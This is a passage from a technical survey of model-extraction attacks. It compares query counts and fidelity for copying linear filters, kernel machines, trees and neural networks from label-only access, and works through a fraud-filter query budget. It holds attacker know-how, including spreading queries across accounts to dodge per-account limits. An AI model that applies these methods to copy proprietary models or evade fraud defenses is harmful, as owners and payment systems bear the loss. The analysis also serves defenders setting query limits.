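The stopping rule in these experiments compares the copy with the victim's secret weights, so a real attacker can't use it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping when the copy had hardly changed for ten rounds in a row. On the digits victim, this rule stopped the attack at 493 queries, with an error of 0.0077. Waiting for twenty stable rounds added ten queries and lowered the error to 0.0073. A copy that has stopped changing may therefore still be far from the precision the attacker wants.

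If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, a geometric error of 0.0001 means the copy and the original disagree on about three inputs in 100,000. For any other D, an attacker with unlabeled inputs can still guarantee a level of fidelity. If two weight vectors of length 1 differ by at most η, their scores on an input x differ by at most η times the length of x, so the copy can disagree with the original only where its own score is within that bound in absolute value. If 0.5 percent of inputs from D have such a small score, the copy's fidelity is at least 99.5 percent.

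### Kernel classifiers and trees

A kernel support vector machine is a linear classifier in a transformed feature space, so its boundary in the original space is curved. To copy such classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the boundary by querying the victim repeatedly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead search with a local copy, which the attacker first trains on a few random inputs. The attacker then generates more random inputs, sends the victim only the one closest to the copy's boundary, and retrains the copy. They report that this takes 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues.

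| Dataset | Earlier attack: queries | Accuracy | Local search: queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

On three of the four datasets, the new attack also stopped at a lower accuracy. If the error falls as 1/n, stopping at 5.5 percent error instead of 1.5 percent cuts queries by a factor of 3.7 without any better choice of inputs. Correcting for this reduces the savings on those three datasets to factors between 1.6 and 3. Only on Adult did the new attack save many queries at equal or better accuracy. Since 48 labels can't determine a complicated boundary, that victim was probably a simple rule on the test inputs. With one measurement per attack, the table can't show whether the error falls exponentially.

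For decision trees, Tramèr and colleagues had used an attack that needs the victim to identify the leaf each input reaches and to accept inputs with missing features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an attack that needs neither. For each random input, the attacker compares the tree that best fits the labels so far with the best-fitting tree that labels this input differently. If the two fit about equally well, the attacker queries the victim on that input. Otherwise the attacker does so only with some probability, and gives the resulting label extra weight to compensate.

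The new attack took 244,188 queries to copy the tree for the Adult dataset, compared with 18,323 for the earlier attack. On a small dataset about irises, the figures were 361 and 246. But on a survey about steak, the new attack took fewer queries than the earlier one, 1,334 compared with 5,205.

These experiments report only task accuracy. The Adult victim is right 81.2 percent of the time and its copy 80.2 percent, so with two classes the fidelity could be anywhere from 61 to 99 percent. On the steak survey, the copy is right 73.1 percent of the time and the victim 52.1 percent, so the fidelity is at most 79 percent. The large query counts are consistent with there being no guaranteed saving for trees that repeat features, but they don't test the growth rate.

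### Networks copied with public data

In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested chosen queries against neural networks that return only labels. Their attacker knows the network's architecture but has no data from its task. It draws queries from a pool of either 120,000 small photographs from ImageNet, a public image collection, or 89,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The attacker uses a tenth of its query budget on random examples and trains a network on the answers. It then uses that network to choose the next batch and retrains from scratch, for ten rounds. A fifth of the budget goes to validation labels.

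One of their selection rules, K-center, seeks variety by picking inputs whose predicted class probabilities are farthest from those of inputs the attacker has already labeled. The table gives the copy's fidelity on the victim's test data, in percent.

| Victim's task | Random, 10,000 labels | K-center, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | K-center, 30,000 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 91.6 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
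| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 67.7 | 70.9 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 93.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.5 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.7 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 74.5 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 90.1 |

Choosing the queries rather than drawing them at random gained between half a point and six points. On CIFAR-10, random selection would need roughly 37,000 labels to match what K-center reached with 30,000. This saving of about a fifth is much smaller than the reduction from 1/ε to log(1/ε) in the bounds.

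The CIFAR-10 figures also rule out exponential decline over the whole range. K-center's disagreement fell from 35.8 percent at 10,000 labels to 21.7 percent at 30,000. If it had kept falling by the same factor for every further 20,000 labels, it would have reached 2.3 percent at 120,000, but labeling the whole pool left 15 percent. Across the six tasks, K-center's disagreement fell roughly as n^(−0.24) to n^(−0.66) between 10,000 and 30,000 labels. Random selection gave similar exponents on every task except MNIST, where its disagreement fell faster.

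Synthesized inputs did badly. After 100,000 queries of random noise, the CIFAR-10 copy had a fidelity of 10.6 percent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Many of the victim's labels rarely come up on noise, so the copy never learns them. Getting class probabilities instead of labels helped much more than choosing the queries did. With probabilities, 10,000 queries gave 77.3 percent fidelity on CIFAR-10, which takes nearly 30,000 queries with labels alone.

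### Label-only measurements from 2025

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied three CIFAR-10 networks from labels alone, with 180 attack configurations for each. They varied the copy's architecture, the source of the inputs and the number of queries. The table gives fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images for one victim, a ResNet-34 network pretrained on ImageNet. The copies are smaller ResNet-18 networks, also pretrained on ImageNet, and the attacker picks inputs at random from the source.

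| Labels | Images from the victim's training set | Similar public images (CINIC-10) | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.7% | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.9% | 84.1% | 72.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 70.6% |
| 20,000 | 94.1% | 89.1% | 69.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.4% | 91.8% | 74.0% |

With images from the training set, the disagreement halved between 1,000 and about 8,000 labels, and the next 37,000 labels didn't quite halve it again. It fell roughly as n^(−0.35), slower even than the 1/n of the passive baseline. On the linear victim, every halving took 60 to 70 labels.

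These fidelities are much higher than those in *ActiveThief* for the same task, but the two studies used different victim models, pretraining and data. Because of such differences, *SoK* does not rank extraction methods across papers, and recommends that each study publish its whole curve of fidelity against number of queries.

The generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. An attacker who measures fidelity on the wrong distribution can get a misleading figure. The copy trained with 45,000 labels agreed with the victim on 97.5 percent of held-out generated images, but on only 74 percent of real test images. With CINIC-10, the attacker's images underestimated fidelity, giving 83.5 percent agreement compared with 91.8 percent on the test images.

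A mismatch between the attacker's inputs and D thus explains the last column, and probably part of the slow progress in *ActiveThief*. It can't explain the first column, where the inputs come from D. The passive baseline doesn't apply there, because it is informative only when the number of labels exceeds the VC dimension. A ResNet-34 copy reached 96.8 percent fidelity with 45,000 labels. If its VC dimension is of the same order as the number of weights in the victim, about 21 million, the formula d/ε gives about 660 million labels for that fidelity.

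For networks, the general formula is too high by a factor of thousands. It covers every labeling that the architecture can produce, including the narrow spikes that make θ about 1/ε, but a network trained on photographs is a much more regular function. Even so, attacks on networks have not achieved exponential savings. The theory does not guarantee them for this class, and selection rules like K-center choose queries using one trained network instead of the version space.

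### Why trained copies stop short of the victim

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely training can copy a model. They used a victim model to label clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and trained ten copies on the same labels. The copies agreed on 93.4 percent of test images. Giving them the same starting weights and training order as the victim raised this only to 93.7 percent, because small variations in GPU arithmetic were enough to make training runs diverge. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was about 60 percent.

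They conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set cannot exceed a fidelity of about 93.4 percent. The attacker also had the victim's architecture, so a mismatch in architecture does not explain the limit. Many different networks fit the labels, and training picked one of them more or less at random. Fewer networks should fit a larger set of labels, so the limit is specific to that amount of data and that training procedure.

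Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies disagree with their victims mostly on inputs the victims get wrong. With 45,000 labels from the original data and the victims' own architecture, copies matched 95 to 98 percent of the victims' correct answers but only 21 to 51 percent of their wrong ones. A copy can infer the correct answers from what it has learned about the task in general, but the mistakes are scattered, so it has to learn them nearly one at a time.

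Fidelity tends to stay below the victim's accuracy, which they describe as a limit, but one of their own results slightly exceeds it. A ResNet-34 copy agreed with a victim of 91.76 percent accuracy on 91.95 percent of test images. An attacker who wants 99 percent fidelity should still expect more difficulty copying a victim that is 90 percent accurate than one that is 98 percent accurate.

### Data or queries

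*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that published attacks succeed mainly because of the data the attacker starts with. In its simplest attack, the attacker has a random share of the victim's training inputs, queries the victim on all of them, and trains a copy on the answers. Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5 percent accuracy, a tenth of the training data gave a copy with 79.2 percent accuracy, and half gave 92.1 percent. Another victim was a language model with 83.6 percent accuracy on MNLI, a task that involves judging how two sentences relate. The same shares of its training data gave copies with 77.9 and 81.9 percent accuracy.

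They then let the attacker add queries from other sources, such as noise, images from other collections, or 20 million synthetic images. The extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50 percent for an attacker with 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by at most 1.4 percent for an attacker with half of it.

Extra queries of this kind can help only if the victim's answers on unfamiliar inputs reveal something about its behavior on familiar ones. To test this, Shafran and colleagues built a modified victim. It returns the original network's answer when that network is confident about the input. Otherwise it returns a plausible wrong answer, and similar inputs get similar wrong answers. Against this victim the extra queries lost much of their value, and some copies did worse than copies made from the training inputs alone. The effect was weaker for some of the MNLI queries, because Wikipedia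 sentences resemble the task's own data.

In another comparison, they trained copies on the victim's full probabilities, on its labels alone, and on the dataset's true labels. When the attacker had enough of the training data, the three kinds of copy were almost equally accurate and took equally long to train. The attacker was in effect using the victim to label data, which is not always cheaper than buying labels. Commercial labeling of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400, so an attack with 20 million queries saves money only if a query costs less than about $0.00012.

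The evidence on query strategy is less direct, because their basic attacker draws training inputs at random. They cite active learning studies on CIFAR-10 in which the best selection rules gain up to 7 points with 5 percent of the data labeled, and up to 5 points with 10 percent. *ActiveThief* compared strategies directly and found gains of about the same size.

Two later results support the emphasis on data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attacker who queried a classifier of tissue images with everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image. The victim was 85.7 percent accurate and the copies about 35 to 40 percent, so the copies' fidelity was at most about 54 percent. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker used an image generator instead of real data. With 5,000 queries that returned probabilities,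 the CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.8 percent accuracy, while five earlier attacks without real data reached only 10 to 14 percent. For common kinds of images, a public generator may therefore replace much of the data an attacker lacks.

These numbers are all compatible with the bounds. The bounds assume that the attacker already has as many unlabeled inputs from D as it needs, so they don't measure how much access to that data helps.

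In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, unlabeled data replaced more than nine tenths of the attacker's queries. The attacker had the CIFAR-10 training images without labels and used MixMatch, a method that also trains on its own guesses for unlabeled images. With 250 queries that returned probabilities, the copy's fidelity was 88.8 percent. Ordinary training reached 87.4 percent with 4,000 queries.

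This reply is correct about what the bounds guarantee. But when inputs are as hard to collect as card transactions, a small label count is a poor measure of the total effort an attack takes.

The results of Shafran and colleagues don't extend to every class either. The 900 queries against the digits victim needed no data from D. Their own illustration explains why. By their simplified count, two labeled points are enough to find a boundary that is the same straight line everywhere, and the points can be far from the inputs that matter. If the line bends once on either side of the relevant region, an attacker who doesn't know where that region lies needs six points. Labels from distant inputs are useful only if the attacker's class ties the victim's behavior there to its behavior on D, which linear classifiers do completely and large networks hardly do at all.

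Shafran and colleagues also measure accuracy rather than fidelity, and true labels are a good substitute for the victim's answers when the goal is accuracy. On ImageNet, Jagielski and colleagues compared copies trained on the public labels with copies trained on a victim's answers for the same 1.3 million images. For the larger architecture, agreement with the victim on the top five classes was 95.1 percent with public labels and 96.2 percent with the victim's answers. Most of the fidelity came from knowing the task, but an attacker who needs the last few points has to query the victim.

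### Recovering the weights directly

A different kind of attack uses labels to reconstruct a network's weights. It applies to networks of ReLU units, whose decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker works as follows:

1. Find many points where the boundary bends, and measure the direction of the flat piece on each side.
2. Group the bends that come from the same unit, and solve for that unit's weights up to a common sign.
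3. Determine the sign, then move on to the next layer.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* greatly reduced the number of queries needed for the third step. Earlier work found each unit's sign by following the boundary from 100 to 1,000 of the unit's bends, which takes many queries. The new method compares the directions already measured at about 50 bends, so it usually needs no further queries. On an image classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, it found 506 of 510 signs.

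The complete attack copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Copies made by training do worst on inputs like these, which are far from real images.

If the attacker finds each boundary point by binary search, the number of labels should grow only logarithmically with the required precision, as it does for linear victims. The attacker must know the architecture and be able to send any real-valued input, and the victim must compute with high precision.

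Even then, few queries are enough only for units that the attacker can observe switching. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and that ignoring it causes a noticeable error. Observing such a unit switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. As with a very short interval, almost every query misses the inputs that would reveal the unit. The paper's solution is to infer the missing weights from deeper layers, a technique that the end-to-end attack on the 16-unit networks also relies on.

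## Working out a query budget and confirming the result

Suppose an analyst at a payment company must limit how many transactions a customer may send to the fraud filter. The filter multiplies each of 21 features by a secret weight, adds up the results and flags the transaction if the sum is positive. It has no offset, so its boundary passes through the origin and d = 21. The attacker knows everything except the weights and sees only labels. The analyst assumes that every direction is equally likely under D. This assumption makes θ easy to calculate but is unlikely to hold for real transactions.

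The budget figures below set all constants to 1 and leave out the minor logarithms and the δ term, so they show how the counts grow and compare but are not guarantees.

### The budget for a linear filter

For θ, the analyst uses π√d, or 14.4, which is slightly above the value of about 2.5√d found earlier for the sphere.

| | 99% fidelity | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries, d/ε | 2,100 | 21,000 | 210,000 |
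| CAL, θ · d · log₂(1/ε) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Best known growth rate, d · log₂(1/ε) | 140 | 210 | 280 |
| Lower bound for any label-only attack | 81 | 148 | 214 |

At 99 percent fidelity, CAL's bound is only about 4 percent below the passive baseline, while the count in the third row is fifteen times smaller. At 99.99 percent, CAL's bound is 50 times smaller than the baseline. A disagreement bound can therefore miss a large saving at the fidelities most attackers want, and an analyst who relies on CAL's bound in the first column might wrongly conclude that choosing queries doesn't help against this filter.

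With the minor logarithms included, the general formula for CAL with δ = 0.05 gives a higher bound of about 5,800 labels at 99 percent and 11,800 at 99.99 percent. But CAL probably needs fewer labels than the table shows. After t random inputs, the chance that it queries the next one is about θd/t, an estimate that exceeds 1 for the first 300 inputs. Capping it at 1 and adding up the chances over d/ε inputs gives about 890 labels at 99 percent and 2,300 at 99.99 percent.

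The third row is realistic for an attacker who can synthesize inputs. In the experiments of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the same formula predicted 850 labels for a 64-feature victim, and the attack used 900. A pool attacker can also achieve this growth rate on the sphere if the victim's weights are drawn at random, according to a 1997 result by Freund and colleagues described in Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009). The attacker needs about d · log(1/ε) labels and has to look at about (d/ε) · log(1/ε) unlabeled inputs, which for this filter is about 14,000 inputs at 99 percent and 2.8 million at 99.99 percent.

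### A filter that is not quite linear

Suppose the company has added some hand-written exceptions, and the best linear classifier now agrees with the filter on only 98 percent of inputs. The mismatch floor ν is then 0.02, so no linear copy can reach 99 percent agreement, however many labels the attacker collects. A target of 97.5 percent allows a total error of 0.025, which leaves ε = 0.005 above the floor.

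For random queries, the leading term of the passive baseline is νd/ε², or 16,800 labels. The leading term of Hanneke's 2025 bound for chosen queries is ν²d/ε², or 336 labels, which is smaller by a factor of 1/ν = 50.

However, 336 labels may not be enough, because Hanneke's bound, as Sharma quotes it, has a second term of order d/ε, which is 4,200 here. The passive count has a term of the same size, so the totals are about 21,000 labels for random queries and 4,540 for chosen ones. The guaranteed saving is therefore less than a factor of five. On a favorable distribution like this one, the second term may be far too high.

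The next table changes one quantity at a time. The target stays at 97.5 percent, so a higher floor leaves a smaller ε.

| Case | Random queries | Older disagreement-based bound | Hanneke's 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 21, θ = 14.4, ν = 2% | 21,000 | 7,150 | 4,540 |
| d doubled to 42, so θ = 20.4 | 42,000 | 20,200 | 9,070 |
| θ doubled to 28.8 | 21,000 | 14,300 | 4,540 |
| ν lowered to 1% | 2,330 | 1,970 | 1,410 |
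| ν raised to 2.4% | 525,000 | 177,000 | 33,100 |

The floor matters most. Raising it by less than half a percentage point shrinks ε from 0.005 to 0.001, which multiplies the passive count by 25. Doubling the number of features only doubles the passive count, but it nearly triples the older bound because θ rises too. Doubling θ alone affects only the older bound.

An attacker facing a floor of 2.4 percent would probably settle for 97 percent fidelity, which takes about 17,500 random labels instead of 525,000. The analyst should therefore consider the whole range of targets near the floor. Unlike the attacker, the analyst can label any number of inputs for free and estimate ν by fitting linear classifiers to the filter's outputs.

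### Confirming the copy from the version space

The attacker also needs to know when to stop querying. If the filter is linear, it is in the version space, the set of linear classifiers consistent with every answer so far. The copy's distance from the farthest of these classifiers therefore bounds its disagreement with the filter.

For linear classifiers, the attacker can bound that distance with standard software. Let v be the copy's unit-length weight vector. The attacker picks 20 directions at right angles to v and to each other. For each direction, the attacker solves two linear programs, one for each sign, to find how far the survivors can tilt away from v. If every survivor tilts by at most 0.007 in each direction, the total tilt of any survivor is at most 0.007 · √20 ≈ 0.031. Dividing by π gives a disagreement of at most 1 percent. Combining the directions this way can overstate the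 true tilt by a factor of up to √20. Making up for that takes about two more halvings, or 45 labels at the rate in the third row of the budget table.

This certificate is valid only if the filter is linear. In the earlier example, which used thresholds to copy a victim with an exception, binary search narrowed the version space almost to a point while the copy was still wrong on 20 percent of inputs. A method such as A² can establish that the copy is within ε of the best classifier in its class, but not how good that best classifier is.

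### Confirming the copy with a random test

Without the certificate, the attacker can draw fresh inputs at random from D, query the victim on them and count how often the copy disagrees. As in the calculation for random queries, if there are no disagreements in about 3/ε labels, the attacker can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the copy's disagreement rate is at most ε.

| Target fidelity | Labels to learn, d · log₂(1/ε) | Labels to confirm, with no disagreements |
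|---|---|---|
| 99% | 140 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 210 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 280 | 30,000 |

At 99.99 percent, the test needs more than a hundred times as many labels as learning did. Choosing the queries reduced the number of labels needed for learning, but it doesn't help with the test, which has to sample ordinary inputs because the copy's mistakes could be anywhere. At the prices Chandrasekaran and colleagues list, 30,000 online predictions cost $3 from Amazon and $15 from Microsoft, so a query limit is more of an obstacle here than the price.

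A good copy can also fail the test. A copy with 99.5 percent fidelity gets through 300 random queries without a disagreement only 22 percent of the time. The attacker could use a longer test that allows some disagreements. For 95 percent confidence that fidelity is at least 99 percent, allowing one disagreement raises the number of test labels to 473, and allowing five raises it to 1,049. A test that passes 95 percent of copies with 99.5 percent fidelity and rejects 95 percent of those with 99 percent needs about 3,100 labels.

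The attacker can save labels by making the copy better than it needs to be. A copy with 99.983 percent fidelity passes the 300-label test 95 percent of the time. Reaching that fidelity takes about 260 labels at the growth rate above, only 120 more than reaching 99 percent. Including the test, the attacker uses about 560 labels.

With a mismatch floor, more queries can't give the attacker this extra fidelity. If the copy disagrees with the victim on about 2.5 percent of inputs, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes labels for about 3,700 random inputs. Confirming the copy may then take nearly as many labels as the 4,540 in Hanneke's bound for learning it.

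### When confirming is harder than learning

*The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, 2008) formally distinguishes between reaching a target error and knowing that one has reached it. For the *verifiable* label complexity, the attacker must output both a copy and an upper bound on its disagreement with the victim. With probability at least 1 − δ, that bound must be correct and no larger than ε. For the *true* label complexity, the attacker only has to output a copy whose disagreement with the victim is at most ε, with the same probability.

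The number of labels needed to make a good copy can differ from the number needed to confirm that it is good when the first number depends on the victim. When inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere, every filter through the origin is equally hard to copy. If a proven label count with known constants covers all of these filters, the attacker can stop after that many labels and know that the copy is good.

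The situation is different for filters that flag either one interval of scores or nothing. If the filter flags nothing, a copy that also flags nothing is perfect without any queries, but the attacker needs on the order of 1/ε labels to rule out a flagged interval of probability ε. If the filter flags a fraction w of inputs, the attacker finds a flagged input after about 1/w labels and then needs few more to locate the interval's endpoints. An attacker who has found nothing after 1,000 labels can't tell whether the filter flags nothing or flags an interval the queries missed.

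Balcan and colleagues showed that this gap explains many of the known examples in which choosing queries seemed useless. They proved that, for any class of finite VC dimension and any D, some active method reaches error ε using a number of labels that grows more slowly than 1/ε for each fixed victim. The lower bounds of order 1/ε still hold for the verifiable count. For linear classifiers with an offset under the uniform distribution, they obtained exponential savings in the unverifiable count. They also constructed distributions, which they call somewhat contrived, on which some simple classes allow no exponential saving in either count.

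Their method for turning such results into an attack divides H into pieces that are each easy to learn. For intervals, one piece contains every interval of positive width, and the other contains only the classifier that flags nothing. The attacker learns a separate copy for each piece, then compares the copies to choose one. From a budget of t labels, the attacker spends t/(4i²) on piece i and reserves up to half the budget for the comparisons. With δ = 0.05, the rule allows five pieces only when t is at least 21,600, and at that minimum the fifth piece gets 216 labels.

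Bounds on unverifiable label complexity are a poor guide to an actual query budget. Hanneke says in *Activized Learning* that this quantity is useful for designing algorithms, not for predicting how many labels an application will need. An attacker using a method with only this kind of guarantee can have an excellent copy without being able to tell. The queries needed to confirm a copy therefore offer no protection against an attacker willing to use an untested one.

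### Universal rates for a fixed victim

A company usually deploys one filter for some time, while its inputs come from roughly the same distribution. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), studied how fast the error can fall in that situation as the number of labels n grows. A class has the universal rate R(n) if one method guarantees, for every victim in the class and every distribution, an expected error of at most

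C · R(cn),

where the constants C and c may depend on the victim and the distribution. In a uniform bound, the same constants have to work for all of them.

Every class provably falls into exactly one of four groups. The rates for random queries come from earlier work by Bousquet and colleagues (2021).

| Best rate with chosen pool queries | Example | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily fast | thresholds on whole numbers | e^(−n) |
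| e^(−n) | thresholds and intervals on a line | 1/n |
| Faster than 1/n, but for some distributions only barely | linear classifiers | 1/n |
| Arbitrarily slow | the class of all classifiers | arbitrarily slow |

Intervals are in the second group even though their star number is infinite. Once the attacker has found one accepted input, only two threshold problems remain, and the classifiers still consistent with the answers have a star number of 4. In general, a class is in one of the first two groups if it has no infinite *star tree*, which is an endless sequence of ever larger star sets where the next set is still possible after every combination of answers so far. Linear classifiers on two or more features have an infinite star tree, because points on a curve such as a parabola form star sets of every size.

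An exponential rate can still be very slow. Suppose the filter flags a single interval containing one transaction in a thousand, and the attacker searches for that interval with random queries. Until a query lands in it, the copy flags nothing and disagrees with the filter on 0.1 percent of inputs. The expected disagreement after n queries is at least 0.001 · 0.999ⁿ. This bound falls exponentially but takes 693 labels to halve, compared with one label per halving in a binary search for a threshold.

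The third group covers the analyst's linear filter only if nothing is known about D. If D is known to be uniform on the sphere, the error falls exponentially. The theorem also limits the attacker to a pool of fixed size, though the attacker can choose any size in advance. If the attacker could ask any yes-or-no question about sets of unlabeled inputs, the error for linear classifiers would fall exponentially for every distribution. Sharma leaves open whether limiting the attacker to a pool of polynomial size can slow the error to a polynomial rate for one fixed D that satisfies the two conditions for replacing synthesized queries.

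An attacker with a fixed quota, such as 500 queries, can't use a universal rate to predict how good the copy will be, because C and c are unknown. The rate does indicate how the copy should improve if the attacker keeps requesting labels from the same filter.

### Checking someone else's estimate

Anyone estimating a query budget should state the distribution used for the queries and for measuring fidelity. CAL's figure of 2,000 labels depends on the uniform distribution over the sphere. *Active and Passive Learning of Linear Separators under Log-Concave Distributions* proves a bound on θ of order √d · log(1/ε) for log-concave distributions that have mean zero and the same variance in every direction. Setting the constant to 1 gives a θ of about 30 at 99 percent fidelity and a CAL bound of about 4,200 labels, twice the passive baseline. Real transactions are skewed and full of zeros, so an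 estimate that applies the sphere's θ = 14.4 to them has little support.

The type of access can change the count even more. With exact confidence scores, 21 queries would be enough to copy this filter, and a single exact counterfactual would reveal its boundary. Bounds for pool queries don't apply when an attacker can send invented transactions. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces (2025)* gives an example in which inputs are Gaussian and a linear filter with an offset flags only a fraction p of them. If the filter is exactly linear, the attacker can find a flagged input with a few queries very far from ordinary values. If it is only approximately linear, the search takes on the order of the smaller of 1/p and 1/ε queries, even with synthesized inputs.

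The analyst also has to count labels per attacker rather than per account, because with a limit of 100 queries per account, an attacker needs only two accounts to carry out the 140-label attack.

The estimate is reliable only if the assumed class fits the victim, so that needs checking too. If the company replaced the linear filter with a decision tree of depth 3 on a grid of n = 1,000,000 inputs, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' bound on θ would be of order ln³(n), about 2,600. But θ(ε) can't exceed 1/ε, which is 100 at 99 percent fidelity, so the bound adds no useful information. An exact count for linear filters wouldn't carry over to the tree either, because even the best linear copy may disagree with the tree on a large share of inputs.

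*Realizable Active Learning Notes* (Jamieson, 2010), the Washington lecture notes cited earlier for values of θ, gives full bounds for CAL and for random queries, with the constants written out so they are easier to check. With d = 21, θ = 14.4 and δ = 0.05, the bounds compare as follows.

| | 99% fidelity | 99.99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries, constants set to 1 | 2,100 | 210,000 |
| Random queries, Jamieson's constants | 84,000 | 12.6 million |
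| CAL, constants set to 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| CAL, Jamieson's constants | 222,000 | 445,000 |

The proven counts are 40 to 111 times higher. There is still no saving at 99 percent and a large one at 99.99 percent, although the latter falls from 50-fold to 28-fold. Using a proven constant for one method and a constant of 1 for another could produce almost any estimated saving.

The most serious mistake for a defender is to treat an upper bound as protection. Hanneke's 2014 survey notes that disagreement-based bounds are often close to the number of labels the algorithm uses, but that the algorithm is sometimes not the best one available. Even if CAL needs exactly 2,000 labels, a limit of 1,000 isn't safe, because an attacker using a better method needs only about 140.

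Only a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs can justify a query limit. For this filter, no label-only attack can guarantee a fidelity above about 92 percent with 20 labels, 97 percent with 50, or 99.5 percent with 100. An attacker who already knows the approximate weights could do better. A merchant who processes a few hundred payments a day would reach any of these limits within hours.
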